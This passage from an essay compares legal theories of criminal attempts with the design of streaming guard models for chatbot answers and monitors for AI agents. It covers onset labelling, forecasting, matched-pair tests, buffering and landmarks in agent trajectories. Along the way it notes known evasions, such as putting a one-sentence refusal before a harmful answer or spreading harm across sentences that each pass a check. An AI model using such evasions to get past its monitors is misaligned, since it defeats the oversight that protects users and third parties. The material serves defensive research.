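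He then proposed a rationale of his own. Suppose a court sentenced each man who attempted murder to the same risk of death he had imposed on his victim. A man who created an 80 percent risk would draw from a bundle of eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw would mean execution. In one sense, the court would treat everyone who created that risk alike.

Lewis changed this scheme one detail at a time. An official could draw the straws before the trial, and the winners could serve a short sentence so that nobody gets off entirely. Instead of drawing straws, the official could re-enact the crime with a stand-in victim and execute the culprit if the stand-in died. Finally, the original crime could serve as the draw, with the culprit losing if the victim dies. We already punish Dee and Dum this way. Dee is no guiltier for succeeding than he would be for drawing a short straw.

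Lewis did not think the argument quite worked. He wrote out a debate over whether a lottery treats equally guilty people equally, and concluded that the "Yes" side was winning but that truth and justice were somehow with the "No" side. His rationale at least separates how guilty someone is from what happens to him as a result, which the harm view combines.

### The danger view

According to the danger view, exposing others to a risk without justification is wrong, and the risk exists when the person acts, whatever happens later. Dee and Dum therefore committed the same wrong. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2012), in *The Locus of Culpability*, defend an especially strict version. They hold that results add no blame, and that a person becomes culpable only by unleashing an unjustifiable risk that he no longer completely controls. The philosopher Alec Walen traces this to their concern with control,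 since people control their choices but not what happens after they unleash such a risk.

This puts the start of culpability very late. Ashton's slow assassin can still lower the gun while he takes aim, so he has not yet exposed his victim to the risk of a deliberate shot. Rizzo's gang, driving around in search of a payroll, would not be culpable for the robbery, and neither would Campbell outside the post office. A man who lights a long fuse has not unleashed the explosion while he can certainly stamp it out, but he becomes culpable once there is a real chance that he could not reach it in time. The result is often close to that of the old last act test, but culpability here depends on whether he can still undo the danger rather than on whether he has finished his part.

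Many people will find it absurd to say that a man aiming a loaded gun at someone has done nothing wrong yet. Defenders can reply that he has probably done something wrong already, since guns go off by accident and pointing one at someone terrifies them. But these are smaller wrongs than attempted murder. Defenders can also say that anyone nearby may disarm him at once, because stopping a threat does not require proof of guilt.

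A deeper difficulty is how to measure the risk. Lewis distinguished four meanings of risk: the objective chance, the estimate of an observer with every detail instruments could supply, a reasonable estimate for someone who knew only what the criminal knew, and the criminal's own estimate. If Dum's target was wearing a good vest, the objective chance of death may have been close to zero. To blame Dum fully, the danger theorist has to measure the risk by what Dum knew or believed. Alexander and colleagues judge people by the risks they believe they are taking. This keeps their theory consistent but brings it much closer to the intent view, since a person could then be culpable for a danger that never existed.

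### The intent view

The intent view holds that people deserve blame for their choices. Someone who attempts a crime has chosen to commit it, and whether the crime succeeds is not part of that choice. Kant similarly wrote that a good will that achieves nothing would still "sparkle like a jewel", and Nagel assumes he would have said the same kind of thing about a bad will.

Gideon Yaffe developed a detailed modern version in *Attempts* (2010). He argued that if a legislature may justly forbid some conduct, it may also forbid people to try it. On his account, a person attempts a crime if his intention commits him to every element of it and that commitment guides what he does. Someone trying to handle stolen goods, for example, must be committed to the goods being stolen as well as to handling them. Idle wishes are not attempts because they do not guide conduct.

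If the wrong lies in the will, there seems to be no reason to wait for an act, and the law would be punishing thoughts. One reason to wait is that someone may not have settled on anything until he acts. Many people imagine revenge in detail and would be horrified to find themselves doing it. Another reason is that acts are the best evidence of intention. This reason is weaker, because it makes the act a formality when other evidence, such as a full diary, is already overwhelming.

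The philosopher R. A. Duff makes a more fundamental objection in *Criminal Attempts* (1996). He defends an "objectivist" account, in which criminal liability depends partly on a person's actual impact on the world and not only on their intentions and beliefs. For Duff, an attempted murder is an attack, something a person does to somebody else and not just a state of mind. He also thinks it matters that the attack failed. Everyone, including the attacker if he comes to his senses, should be relieved that the victim is alive, and a lighter sentence is a way to express that relief.

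Duff's account explains our reactions to Dum well. It is less clear that relief should reduce a sentence, since we could be relieved and still punish Dum in full.

### Attempting the impossible

An *impossible attempt* is one that could not have succeeded given the facts. The standard example is a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket. Such cases are useful because the intention is present without the harm, and often without the danger.

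For a strict harm theorist, a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket has done very little wrong. On the intent view, he is as guilty as if the pocket had held a wallet. On the danger view, his guilt depends on how one measures risk. Nobody could have lost anything from that pocket, but people who reach into strangers' pockets usually find something, and he didn't know this one was empty.

English judges struggled for years with whether someone can be guilty of attempting an impossible crime. Under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, someone can be guilty of an attempt even if the full offence could never have succeeded, and courts must judge the accused's intention by what he or she believed the facts to be. In *Anderton v Ryan* (1985), however, the House of Lords, then the highest court, acquitted a woman who had bought a video recorder that she wrongly believed was stolen. The majority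 thought her purchase was "objectively innocent". They worried about convicting people such as a man who takes his own umbrella from a stand, meaning to steal it and believing it is someone else's.

The same court reversed its position a year later, in *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986). While Shivpuri was visiting India, a man offered him £1,000 to receive a suitcase of drugs in England and distribute the contents. A courier brought the suitcase to Cambridge. Shivpuri took one package to Southall station to hand it over, and officers arrested him there. He confessed that he had believed the packages held heroin or cannabis, but analysis showed the powder was snuff or similar harmless vegetable matter.

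Nothing Shivpuri carried could have hurt anyone the way heroin does, so a strict harm theorist would find little to condemn. The danger was also minimal by any objective measure, although it was serious if judged by what he believed. On the intent view, he was as guilty as a real heroin dealer. The House of Lords upheld his convictions for attempting to deal with and harbour prohibited drugs, and overruled *Anderton v Ryan*. Lord Bridge, who had written one of the leading opinions in that case, said the decision was wrong.

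Bridge's main argument was that *every* failed attempt is objectively innocent, because no crime has resulted. A man who stabs his own bolster believing it to be his enemy has attempted murder, but if he knows it is a bolster, the same movement is innocent because his intention is different. This is a convincing interpretation of the Act, but as moral philosophy it overlooks danger. A shot that misses by an inch puts a person at risk, while a knife in a bolster does not, and someone could reasonably think that this matters.

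The Law Commission had foreseen the umbrella problem. It accepted that the man would be guilty in theory, but thought nobody would prosecute him in practice. It had said the same about a buyer who wrongly believes that cheap goods are stolen, but prosecutors soon brought such a case against Mrs Ryan.

American law has moved in a similar direction. Courts used to distinguish *factual* impossibility, such as pulling the trigger of an unloaded gun, from *legal* impossibility, such as shooting a stuffed deer out of season. Only legal impossibility was a defence, but no one could state the difference reliably. In *People v Thousand*, a 2001 Michigan case that CALI reprints, a man sent sexual material to "Bekka", who appeared to be a fourteen-year-old girl but was really a sheriff's deputy. The lower courts dismissed the charge because there was no child. Michigan's supreme court refused to accept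 impossibility as a defence to attempt, and noted that most American jurisdictions had already abolished it. The messages endangered no child, but the man may well have been a danger to real children, so someone who cares about danger can support the result if they count the danger of the person as well as that of the act.

Courts follow the intent view only in part. If Shivpuri had known that he was carrying snuff, and had wrongly believed that importing snuff was illegal, he would have attempted no crime, because believing that an act is an offence does not make it one. The Model Penal Code also lets a judge reduce or dismiss a charge if the conduct was so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor the person is a public danger. The usual example is sticking pins in a doll to kill a neighbour.

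Penalties for attempts also vary. Under the federal statute used against Mandujano, an attempted drug offence carries the same penalties as the completed one, but Michigan's general attempt statute caps the sentence for an attempt at five years, even if the completed crime is punishable by life in prison. So a legislature can define attempts largely by intention and still make the punishment depend largely on whether the crime was completed.

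### Intentions with conditions attached

Lewis's argument for treating Dee and Dum alike depended on neither having a choice left to make. He set aside cases of preparation, where he said leniency might be easier to understand. Someone still preparing has a choice left, and several things may have to happen before he makes it.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler (who later published as Ferzan) argued in a 1997 article on inchoate crimes that intentions about future conduct are conditional. A man who intends to rob a shop on Friday intends to do it if the guard has gone, his friend brings the car, and he still wants the money by then. He may never have put most of these conditions into words, and some will not occur to him until they fail.

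William Thoman's case, which CALI describes, shows that an intention to kill can depend on many conditions. Thoman wanted to kill a doctor who had treated his late wife, and asked a friend to help him get a gun. In a recorded call, he said the doctor would be "taken care of" one way or another. But he also said that even with a gun he would have needed a more developed plan, that killing the doctor himself was just an option for now, and that he would phone the friend before doing anything. He had noticed that the hospital doors were wide enough for his truck, but had not acted because other people might be hurt. South Dakota's supreme court upheld his conviction for solicitation in 2021, though no one can know whether he would have killed the doctor.

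Some simple arithmetic shows why early steps are weak evidence of what someone will do. Suppose our robber's intention is quite sincere, and there is a 70 percent chance that the guard will leave, an 80 percent chance that the friend will come and a 60 percent chance that his own nerve will hold. If these are independent, the chance of a robbery is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 34 percent. Once the guard has left and the friend has arrived, it rises to 60 percent, although the man's intention has not changed at all. (The numbers are invented, and real conditions are rarely independent.)

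Some conditions do not make a person less culpable. A robber who will shoot only if the cashier refuses to hand over the money has made a firm and very bad decision, and whether he shoots now depends on the cashier. Conditions about a person's own future state of mind are different. Someone who will go ahead with a crime only if he still feels angry on Friday has not fully decided, and even on the intent view he has not yet shown the same will as Dee.

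However, evidence too weak to prove what someone would have done can still justify a precaution. A 34 percent chance of a robbery is far too low to prove that the man would have gone through with it, but it is far higher than the chance for an ordinary customer, and any sensible shopkeeper who knew of it would lock the door.

### From blame to intervention

If someone turned these theories directly into rules for interrupting an AI system, the harm view would support waiting until the harm is complete, because the serious wrong does not occur before then. The danger view would support interrupting when harm is likely, with the risk judged from what the system's operator can know. The intent view would support interrupting when intent is evident, even if the plan could never work.

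But the point at which a person becomes culpable need not be the point at which others should intervene. This is clearest in the strict version of the danger view, where Alexander and colleagues hold that a person becomes culpable when he can no longer withdraw the risk. By then it may be too late for anyone else to stop it. Suppose a user has an AI agent send a stranger's medical records to a blackmailer. On their theory, the user may become culpable only when he can no longer cancel the message. The operator needs to step in earlier, while cancelling still works.

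Blame depends on what a person chose and controlled, while the case for intervening depends on what harm can still be prevented, how likely and how bad it is, and what would be lost by interrupting. A toddler who picks up a loaded gun deserves no blame, but everyone in the room should try to take it from him. The man with the doll and pins may deserve a good deal of blame, but stopping him isn't urgent. Even a harm theorist who thinks Dum did much less wrong than Dee has good reason to knock the gun out of Dum's hand before he fires.

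## When does a half-written answer become harmful?

Suppose a burglar asks a chatbot for the code to his neighbour's safe, and the chatbot has it. If the answer stops after "The code is 4917, and once the door is open you should", the burglar has what he needs by the fourth word, and the rest of the sentence hardly matters. If it stops after "Of course! Here is how to get into your neighbour's safe. First," he has learnt nothing.

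A reader would expect either fragment to lead to a harmful answer, but only the first is already harmful. Interrupting the second protects the neighbour, but the burglar already has some advice from the first, so interrupting it only withholds the rest.

Words can also do harm without being useful to anybody. "You are a worthless" is hurtful even without its noun, and a threat can frighten someone before the sentence is finished. Such text is harmful in itself, not just as a step towards later harm, like the threatening letter that English law treats as a complete offence.

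### What the reader can do with a fragment

How harmful a fragment is depends partly on what the reader already knows and can do. Suppose each try at the safe takes ten seconds. Without help, the burglar needs about 28 hours to try all 10,000 codes. Once the chatbot has written the first digit, he needs at most 2.8 hours, after the second about 17 minutes, and after the third 100 seconds. If he has all night, the first digit is enough. If the safe locks for good after three wrong tries, even three digits give him only a 30 percent chance. And if he already knows the last three digits, the first one completes the code.

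Public availability matters for a similar reason. If 4917 is the factory setting and anyone can download the manual, the chatbot has done little more than save the burglar a search. But if the public facts are scattered over fifty documents and mixed with errors, an answer that collects and corrects them could help a great deal. Availability hardly matters for some harms, such as insults, which can hurt just as much when repeated.

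A guard model has very little information about the reader, so the people who write its rules have to rely mostly on the text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open guard model for streamed answers whose rules test whether an answer gives "uplift", meaning practical help towards a harm. A nurse asking about overdose thresholds uses much the same vocabulary as someone who intends harm. The rules therefore separate harmful answers from harmless ones mainly by how specific and usable the details are, and they count a merely rude answer as safe.

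This is a sensible substitute, but it assumes a typical reader, so it can't distinguish a burglar who lacks one digit from one who lacks four.

### Boundary detection

The *onset* is the first point at which the text produced so far is itself harmful. Lenin and colleagues locate it at the first character of the earliest passage that makes the answer unsafe under the rules. If an answer restates the question, adds a warning and then gives a dangerous procedure, the onset is where the procedure begins. *Boundary detection* means training a guard to recognise when an unfinished answer has passed the onset.

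Every token in the training data needs a label. If a harmful answer has its onset at token *o*, the tokens before it (t < o) get the label 0 and all the others (t ≥ o) get 1. Every token of a harmless answer gets 0. The guard learns to predict the label from the request and the text so far. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that a cruder method, which gives every token of a harmful answer the label 1, would mark openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they began a harmful answer.

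Li and colleagues argued for checking answers while a model is still writing them, and built a guard called the streaming content monitor to do this. They collected about 29,000 pairs of requests and answers and had a language model judge each sentence. In the harmful sentences, they labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words as harmful. The monitor scores each new token and stops the answer once it has counted *k* harmful tokens.

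The operator can choose *k*. When Li and colleagues raised it, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84 to 98 percent, but the monitor went from stopping about 99 percent of harmful answers to stopping about 91 percent.

On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18 percent of their tokens. It caught about half of them within the first 10 percent and over 80 percent within the first 30 percent. Training on unfinished text greatly reduced false alarms. When Li and colleagues tested a classifier trained on complete answers on partial ones, it wrongly flagged about 37 percent of harmless answers, compared with about 2 percent for a monitor of the same size.

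The 18 percent figure does not mean that harm had always begun by then, because the monitor is also trained to make its verdicts on single tokens agree with a verdict on the whole answer. It therefore learns something about what is likely to follow, as well as where harm begins.

Most later studies compare their guards with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduced. This guard classifies each token as safe, unsafe or controversial as the model generates it, and it flags an answer after two unsafe tokens in a row. According to Lenin and colleagues, its developers found the onsets for its training data by sampling continuations from every prefix, having another guard score them, and looking for the earliest prefix whose continuations were mostly unsafe. A language model then confirmed the choice.

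This method places the boundary at the point from which harm had become likely, which may come before any harmful words. The boundary is therefore partly a prediction, and boundary detection and forecasting differ less than their names suggest.

A guard that waits for two or more suspicious tokens avoids false alarms from isolated words, but it can miss very short harmful answers. A reply of just "4917" might end before the guard could stop it. Lenin and colleagues therefore required their English guard to be able to stop harmful answers of one to three tokens. It stops an answer if it rates one token at least 97.5 percent likely to be unsafe, or two consecutive tokens at least 70 percent likely each.

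### Testing whether a guard stops at the right moment

A guard can score well on ordinary tests without detecting where an answer becomes harmful, because most test sets only label whole answers and most harmful answers are harmful almost from the start. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the AI security lab of the Chinese company Ant Group, introduced a test called SingStreamBench to address this. It has 210 answers checked by people, and a larger version has 2,428.

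To label an answer, a language model judged its first sentence, then its first two sentences, and so on, until it reached a prefix that was unsafe. The onset is the start of the sentence that made the difference. The answers come in six tiers:

- ordinary requests and answers;
- harmful requests that the model safely refuses;
- safe openings that continue safely;
- harmful answers that follow background information or a disclaimer;
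- harmful answers to requests with a lot of added context;
- answers to several questions at once, only one of which is harmful.

The Ant Group researchers measured how often a guard scores a randomly chosen token from the harmful part of an answer above a randomly chosen harmless token. On Li and colleagues' data, the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model and Ant Group's best guard both did so about 95 percent of the time. On SingStreamBench, Ant Group's guard reached 96 percent and Qwen3Guard-Stream only 87 percent. Ant Group built both the test and the winning guard, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gap. Still, it is plausible that guards are most likely to go wrong on long harmless openings.

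### Why people can dispute an onset

The right unit of text to label as harmful is not obvious. The *SingProbe Technical Report* criticises labels for single tokens because words are often harmful only in combination, and its researchers found substantial noise when they inspected Li and colleagues' labels by hand. Few people would call "bleach" harmful by itself, even in a sentence that tells someone to drink it. Labelling whole sentences avoids this problem but shows less precisely where the harm begins.

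A few letters can also change what a fragment means. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter that looks for forbidden patterns in streamed text. A pattern for the word "cat" matches as soon as those three letters arrive, but if the next letter is "s", the word is "cats" and the match disappears. The filter acts on the text so far because nobody can recall text once the user has it. It therefore withholds the piece that completes a forbidden pattern, even if the next letter would have cleared it.

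People and guards also differ on where harm begins. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers, chosen because the harmful parts were easy to find. Qwen3Guard-Stream and Li and colleagues' monitor both tended to stop these answers too early. Fang and colleagues think the guards were too sensitive to keywords. Another possible explanation is that training led the guards to flag text that seemed likely to become harmful.

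Some disagreements about whether text is harmful come from differences in policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses the label "controversial" for text that reasonable policies would treat differently. Counting such text as unsafe agrees better with one well-known test set of requests, while counting it as safe agrees better with another. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their guard and judged that about two thirds were real mistakes. In many of the other cases, the test set had the wrong label or its makers had followed a different policy.

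Finally, some harmful answers may have no clear onset. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) used a small Qwen3Guard-Stream model to locate the onset in answers already labeled "unsafe", and the model found one in only 88.4 percent of them. The model probably missed some onsets, and some labels were probably wrong. But an answer can also be harmful as a whole without any single sentence making it so, for example if it consists of many small pieces of advice that are useful only together.

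Anyone building a training set for boundary detection still has to pick one point where the answer becomes harmful. Researchers who have only whole-answer labels must estimate that point. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does so by refining its token labels step by step.

### Forecasting the rest of the answer

A forecasting guard estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be, so it doesn't need to identify the exact point where the text becomes harmful. Kavumba and colleagues built one called StreamGuard. They give the example of an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A boundary detector may still classify this as safe because it contains no instructions yet, while a forecasting guard should give it a high harm score.

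They define the score of a prefix as an average over possible endings:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[ O(x, y₁…yₜ + ỹ) ], with ỹ drawn from q

Here *x* is the user's request, y₁…yₜ is the answer so far, and ỹ is a possible continuation. *O* is a judge that scores the completed answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). *q* gives the probability of each continuation, which depends on who or what is assumed to be writing it. E is the expected value, or average, over all possible continuations.

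Nobody can list every continuation, so Kavumba and colleagues estimate the average by sampling. They let language models finish the answer *m* times, have the judge score each version, and take the mean:

estimate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

Suppose an answer has so far reached "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", and we sample four continuations from each of three writers. The table gives invented results. Each column shows how many of one writer's continuations were of each kind.

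| Continuation | Judge's score | Ordinary model | Cautious model | Model without safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Textbook overview | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Outline without quantities | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full procedure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average** | | **0.40** | **0.05** | **0.88** |

For the ordinary model, the estimate is (0 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.40. The same eight words score 0.05 if the cautious model is writing and 0.88 if the model without safety training is, so the score depends on the model as well as the text. An operator who interrupts at a score of 0.5 would stop only the model without safety training.

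Four samples are also rather few. If 40 percent of the possible endings are harmful, the chance that four samples all miss them is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. With sixteen samples it is about 0.03 percent. Kavumba and colleagues used sixteen, four from each of four models. They needed the samples only to produce training targets. The finished guard scores each prefix without writing any continuations.

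### Does forecasting work better?

Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 harmful answers and compared it with a Qwen3Guard-Stream model of the same size. StreamGuard intervened on time in 92.6 percent of cases, against 89.9 percent for the other model. It completely missed 4.9 percent of the answers, against 7.9 percent, or about 24 fewer misses. On a separate set of harmless answers that resemble dangerous ones, both models raised false alarms about 4.5 percent of the time, so StreamGuard's advantage does not seem to come from flagging everything suspicious.

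However, the test uses a fairly loose definition of "on time", which is any point before the end of the first harmful sentence. By then, the user may have read most of that sentence. In 91 percent of the examples, it was also the first sentence in the answer. We can therefore learn little from the results about answers that turn harmful halfway through, where a forecast would be most useful.

The choice of model to write the continuations also affected the guard's performance. When Kavumba and colleagues took all their sample continuations from one Llama model, the resulting guard was on time in 93.8 percent of cases, compared with 85.9 percent when they used a Qwen model of similar size. The Llama version also raised slightly more false alarms. One likely reason is that the Qwen model more often ended the answers harmlessly.

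A company that guards only its own chatbot could base its forecasts on samples from that chatbot. A guard meant to work with any model has to assume some mixture of models, as StreamGuard does, so its forecasts will overstate the risk from careful models and understate it for careless ones. Users can also trick a cautious model into ignoring its safety training, in which case the table's column for cautious models no longer applies.

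Kavumba and colleagues also tried using the worst sampled continuation instead of the average. In the table, this would raise the ordinary model's score from 0.40 to 1, because one of the four endings was a full procedure. The resulting guard was on time in 95.1 percent of cases, but its false alarms rose from 4.5 to 6.8 percent. With the mildest continuation, the guard was on time in only 82.5 percent of cases. I think the average is the most defensible of the three, since almost any opening has at least one terrible continuation.

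Even a perfectly accurate forecast will sometimes lead to stopping answers that would have been harmless. If the judge gives only scores of 0 or 1, then a prefix with a score of 0.6 would have ended harmlessly four times in ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad false alarms are and how bad the harm would be.

Predicting the rest of an answer can also make a guard more lenient. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, note that a guard may block the phrase "how to overdose" at its last word even if the text is about preventing overdoses. In their system, when the first guard flags an answer, a second check predicts a summary of what will follow and then reasons about the whole. The system blocks the answer only if the second check also finds it unsafe.

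Wang and colleagues tried this on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests. A small Qwen3Guard-Stream model wrongly blocked 28.4 percent on average, while the full system, built on that same model, wrongly blocked 7.2 percent. Without the prediction step, the figure went back up to 28.7 percent. (A much larger Qwen3Guard-Stream model managed 11.4 percent without any such step, so part of the small model's problem was simply its size.)

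### Dual-use prefixes

Nearly every prefix is literally dual-use, because an answer that begins with "The" could end harmfully or harmlessly. The difficult prefixes are those for which both endings are reasonably likely. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". They note that a guard that reacts to this prefix may interrupt a chemistry lesson, while one that waits until the harm is certain may let a dangerous procedure through.

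Sometimes the next word resolves the ambiguity, as it did with the joke about scientists and atoms, but sometimes the ambiguity lasts for several sentences. Li and colleagues describe an answer that opens as a wildlife charity's leaflet might, by condemning poaching and the damage it does to local communities. Then, after the word "However", it gives a step-by-step guide for those determined to poach.

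A refusal can also be a dual-use prefix, as in an answer that begins "I can't help with that, but here is how it is generally done". Lenin and colleagues treat such an answer as harmful from the point where the procedure starts. A guard that becomes less strict after the first five words can therefore miss the harm. They report that anyone could evade an earlier version of their guard by putting a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer.

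Lenin and colleagues made 332 matched pairs to test whether a guard really reads the answer. Each pair has one request and two answers, one that turns harmful partway through and one that never does. A guard gets the pair right only if it stops the harmful answer and allows the other.

Their base guard, trained on 478,532 answers, got 46 of the 332 pairs right (13.9 percent). It stopped both answers in 45.8 percent of the pairs and neither in 40.4 percent. When it stopped a harmful answer, it typically did so about 40 tokens before the onset.

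Lenin and colleagues conclude that the guard's verdicts depended mostly on the request. The stronger evidence for this is that it gave both twins the same verdict in 86 percent of pairs. I am not convinced by their argument that a guard that read the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards, whereas this one never stopped only the harmless twin. A guard that looked only at the request would treat both twins alike every time, so 46 correct pairs and no reversed ones suggest that the answers affected some of its verdicts.

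Other evidence supports their conclusion. In a later, intermediate version of the guard, 37.4 percent of false alarms came within the first three tokens, when there was hardly any answer to judge. At the first token, the average score was already 0.59 for harmless answers that the guard would eventually flag and 0.24 for those it would not. Only the request could explain a difference that early.

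The training data made this shortcut easy to learn. Of the 144,721 harmful answers in it, all but 3,122 were harmful from the first token, so training did little to teach the guard to wait for more of an answer before judging it.

### Suspicion of character

Flagging an answer because of the request is like convicting someone because their character is suspect. The old English offence of loitering with intent let the police arrest "suspected persons" for conduct that might look ordinary in anyone else. Similarly, the base guard could treat a refusal to explain how to make a weapon as harmful because the question was alarming, even though refusing is exactly what the model's developers wanted. In one respect this is worse than judging a man by his own reputation, because the model's answer is judged by what the user wrote.

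A guard cannot ignore the request, however. Lenin and colleagues observe that whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends entirely on what the user asked for. Before the model has written anything, the request is the only evidence of what is coming, but the guard should give it less weight as the answer unfolds. Similarly, a policeman may reasonably watch a known burglar who is walking towards a bank, but he should become less suspicious when the man walks past it.

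### Teaching a guard to read the answer

Lenin and colleagues tried to correct the guard with 106,043 new answers, about half of them harmful. They paired every harmless answer with a harmful answer to the same request, similar in vocabulary and length. About half of the harmful answers began harmlessly. For these, they generated the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began.

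Lenin and colleagues' failed experiments show why the twins matter. When they relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful twins, the rate of false alarms halved, but the guard also caught 17 percentage points fewer harmful answers. It had apparently learnt that whole topics were safe. In another experiment, different models wrote the two twins in each pair. The guard then got 88 percent of the matched pairs right but hardly improved on ordinary tests. They suspect that it had partly learnt to recognise the two models' writing styles.

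For the final guard, the researchers averaged the numerical settings of the original and corrected models. Across six standard test sets, false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912, but averaging undid some of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round, the corrected model alone detected 72.6 percent of mid-answer onsets, while the averaged one detected only 47.6 percent. The researchers preferred the averaged model for its better overall accuracy, but suggest that operators who care more about catching harm early might choose differently.

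### Waiting instead of guessing

If the user has not yet seen a dual-use prefix, the operator can hold it back until the next few words make its meaning clearer, rather than judge it immediately. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this one sentence at a time. The model writes into a hidden buffer, the guard checks each sentence together with everything before it, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. The model writes the next sentence during each check, so the main delay is at the start.

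Yu and colleagues' guard can also label a prefix "uncertain", and the operator can decide whether that label stops the answer or the guard keeps watching. They report that the guard detected 90.5 percent of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of harmless ones.

Holding back each sentence until the guard has checked it would easily solve the problem of "how to overdose", and it would keep the safe code from the burglar if the guard recognised the code. It would not help much with the answer about poaching, because the buffer would release the early sentences before the word "However" arrived, but those sentences are harmless. This method fails mainly when each sentence passes the check by itself but the sentences are harmful together.

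### How well the legal tests fit

Boundary detection is closest to a **completed harm** rule, because the guard waits until harmful text exists. The comparison works well for an insult or a safe code that the user reads immediately, but poorly for most instructions. With instructions for a burglary, for example, the harm that matters is the burglary, which may never happen. If the text is still in a buffer, nobody has even read it. Passing the onset is often more like committing a possession offence, which is complete even if nobody uses the item.

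Unless they flag an answer too early, real detectors also react after the onset. When Zibakhsh and colleagues set the small Qwen3Guard-Stream model to flag at most 5 percent of harmless answers, its median delay was 7 tokens. When they allowed only 1 percent, the delay rose to 17. Either delay is long enough for a model to write out a four-digit code.

Forecasting resembles the *dangerous proximity* test, under which courts consider how near, how probable and how serious the crime was. StreamGuard estimates probability directly, but its judge scores whether the finished answer would be unsafe, not how much damage it could do. An answer with a 95 percent chance of explaining how to dodge a train fare could therefore score higher than one with a 40 percent chance of explaining how to make a nerve agent. An operator could correct this by weighting each score by seriousness. If the nerve agent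 answer were weighted as only a thousand times more serious, it would score 400 and the train fare answer 0.95.

The law's requirement that an attempt come close to the completed crime is harder to build into a forecast. The forecast risk of harm can be high at the first word if the request is bad enough and the model is likely enough to comply, whereas New York's highest court overturned Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery because his gang had not found anyone to rob. The legal test also requires proof of intent, which a forecast doesn't provide. Forecasting is therefore a poor way to assign blame, but these gaps are less of a problem when deciding when to interrupt an answer.

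Matched pairs are most like the *unequivocality* test, under which conduct must show its purpose without a confession. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so a guard can tell them apart only by their content. Similarly, a man who lights his pipe beside a haystack and a man who lights the hay can be told apart by what they do.

However, the strict legal test excludes outside evidence, while a guard needs the request to understand the answer. The New Zealand court in *Johnston* came closer to what a good guard should do when it used the accused's plan to interpret his acts but not as a substitute for them. The pairs also test only a text's content, not anyone's intent. Until the two answers in a pair diverge, no guard can tell them apart by reading them. If the harm would be severe and the operator cannot hold the text back, someone still has to decide whether to interrupt both.

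## At which step does an agent's course of action become an attempt?

An operator who is unsure about a sentence in a model's output can hold it back and read the next one before deciding whether to release it. Operators often can't do this with an agent's actions. To find out what an agent will do after deleting a folder, the operator usually has to let it delete the folder.

Many steps are easy to reverse, such as renaming a file or saving a draft. Sending an email, paying an invoice or wiping a disk that has no backup is hard to reverse, but the software handles all of these steps as ordinary requests to use a tool.

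Whether a step is permissible also depends on what came before it. Emailing the payroll to an outside accountant is routine while the firm employs her and a serious breach once her contract has ended. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a report on agent safety from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, points out that an agent on a long task may rely on a permission that has lapsed since it was granted. An action can also create a duty that falls due much later in the task. For instance, an agent that gives a contractor temporary access to a database should withdraw it when the work is over.

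If the agent never does so, there is a violation but no wrongful step. The law of attempts is not much help, because it is concerned with acts, and the English statute expressly requires one. A monitor could at best object to the agent's next action, perhaps the message reporting that the job is finished.

### Finding the three landmarks

The StepSafe monitor learned from unsafe trajectories marked with a signal (s), a boundary (b) and a last preventable step (h). Gu and colleagues had a language model place these marks, and a second model check them, under fairly precise instructions:

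- The signal is the agent's first action that reveals concrete preparation for the later violation, or an intention to commit it. A risky request from the user is not enough.
- The boundary is the first action that "executes, attempts, materially enables, communicates, or commits to" the harmful behaviour. Harmless information gathering does not count merely because something bad follows.
- The last preventable step is the first action that makes the harm irreversible, for example by delivering private data. Blocking that action still works, because the monitor gives its verdict before the software carries the action out.

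The boundary is broader than most legal definitions of an attempt because "materially enables" would cover someone who only supplies the means. The law usually deals with suppliers through separate offences.

The labelling model must also mark a failed attempt at an irreversible action as if it had succeeded, such as when a server rejects an agent's request to delete a database. Shivpuri was similarly guilty of an attempt even though his powder was harmless, but that was because he meant to commit the crime. A monitor has to judge the deletion request before anyone knows whether the server will accept it, so letting it through is the same mistake either way. The labelling rule also applies to an agent that tries to delete the wrong database by mistake, even though a criminal attempt can't be accidental.

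When Gu and colleagues score a monitor, they likewise penalize it as much for missing a deletion that failed as for missing one that succeeded. This is a sensible way to grade a monitor, which controls its verdict but not what happens on the server. Anyone who thinks that Dum deserves a lighter sentence than Dee would object to the same rule as a principle of punishment.

### One leak, step by step

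Suppose a city council asks an agent for a report on rent arrears. The council's policy lets the agent read tenants' files and send the results to the finance team, but forbids it from sending tenants' data to anyone else. The mail system holds every message to an outside address until the sender confirms it.

An attempt requires intention, and whether an agent intends anything is a separate question, so the last column of the table is for a human clerk who takes the same steps and intends to leak the files. The placings are estimates, made on the assumption that the leak would be a crime.

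| Step | Action | Landmark | Legal test first met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the tenants' files | | |
| 2 | Copies names, addresses and debts into a spreadsheet | | |
| 3 | Writes the report | | |
| 4 | Starts an email and enters the address of a debt-collection firm | Signal (s) | Substantial step, if other evidence shows the purpose |
| 5 | Attaches the spreadsheet | | Substantial step, without such evidence |
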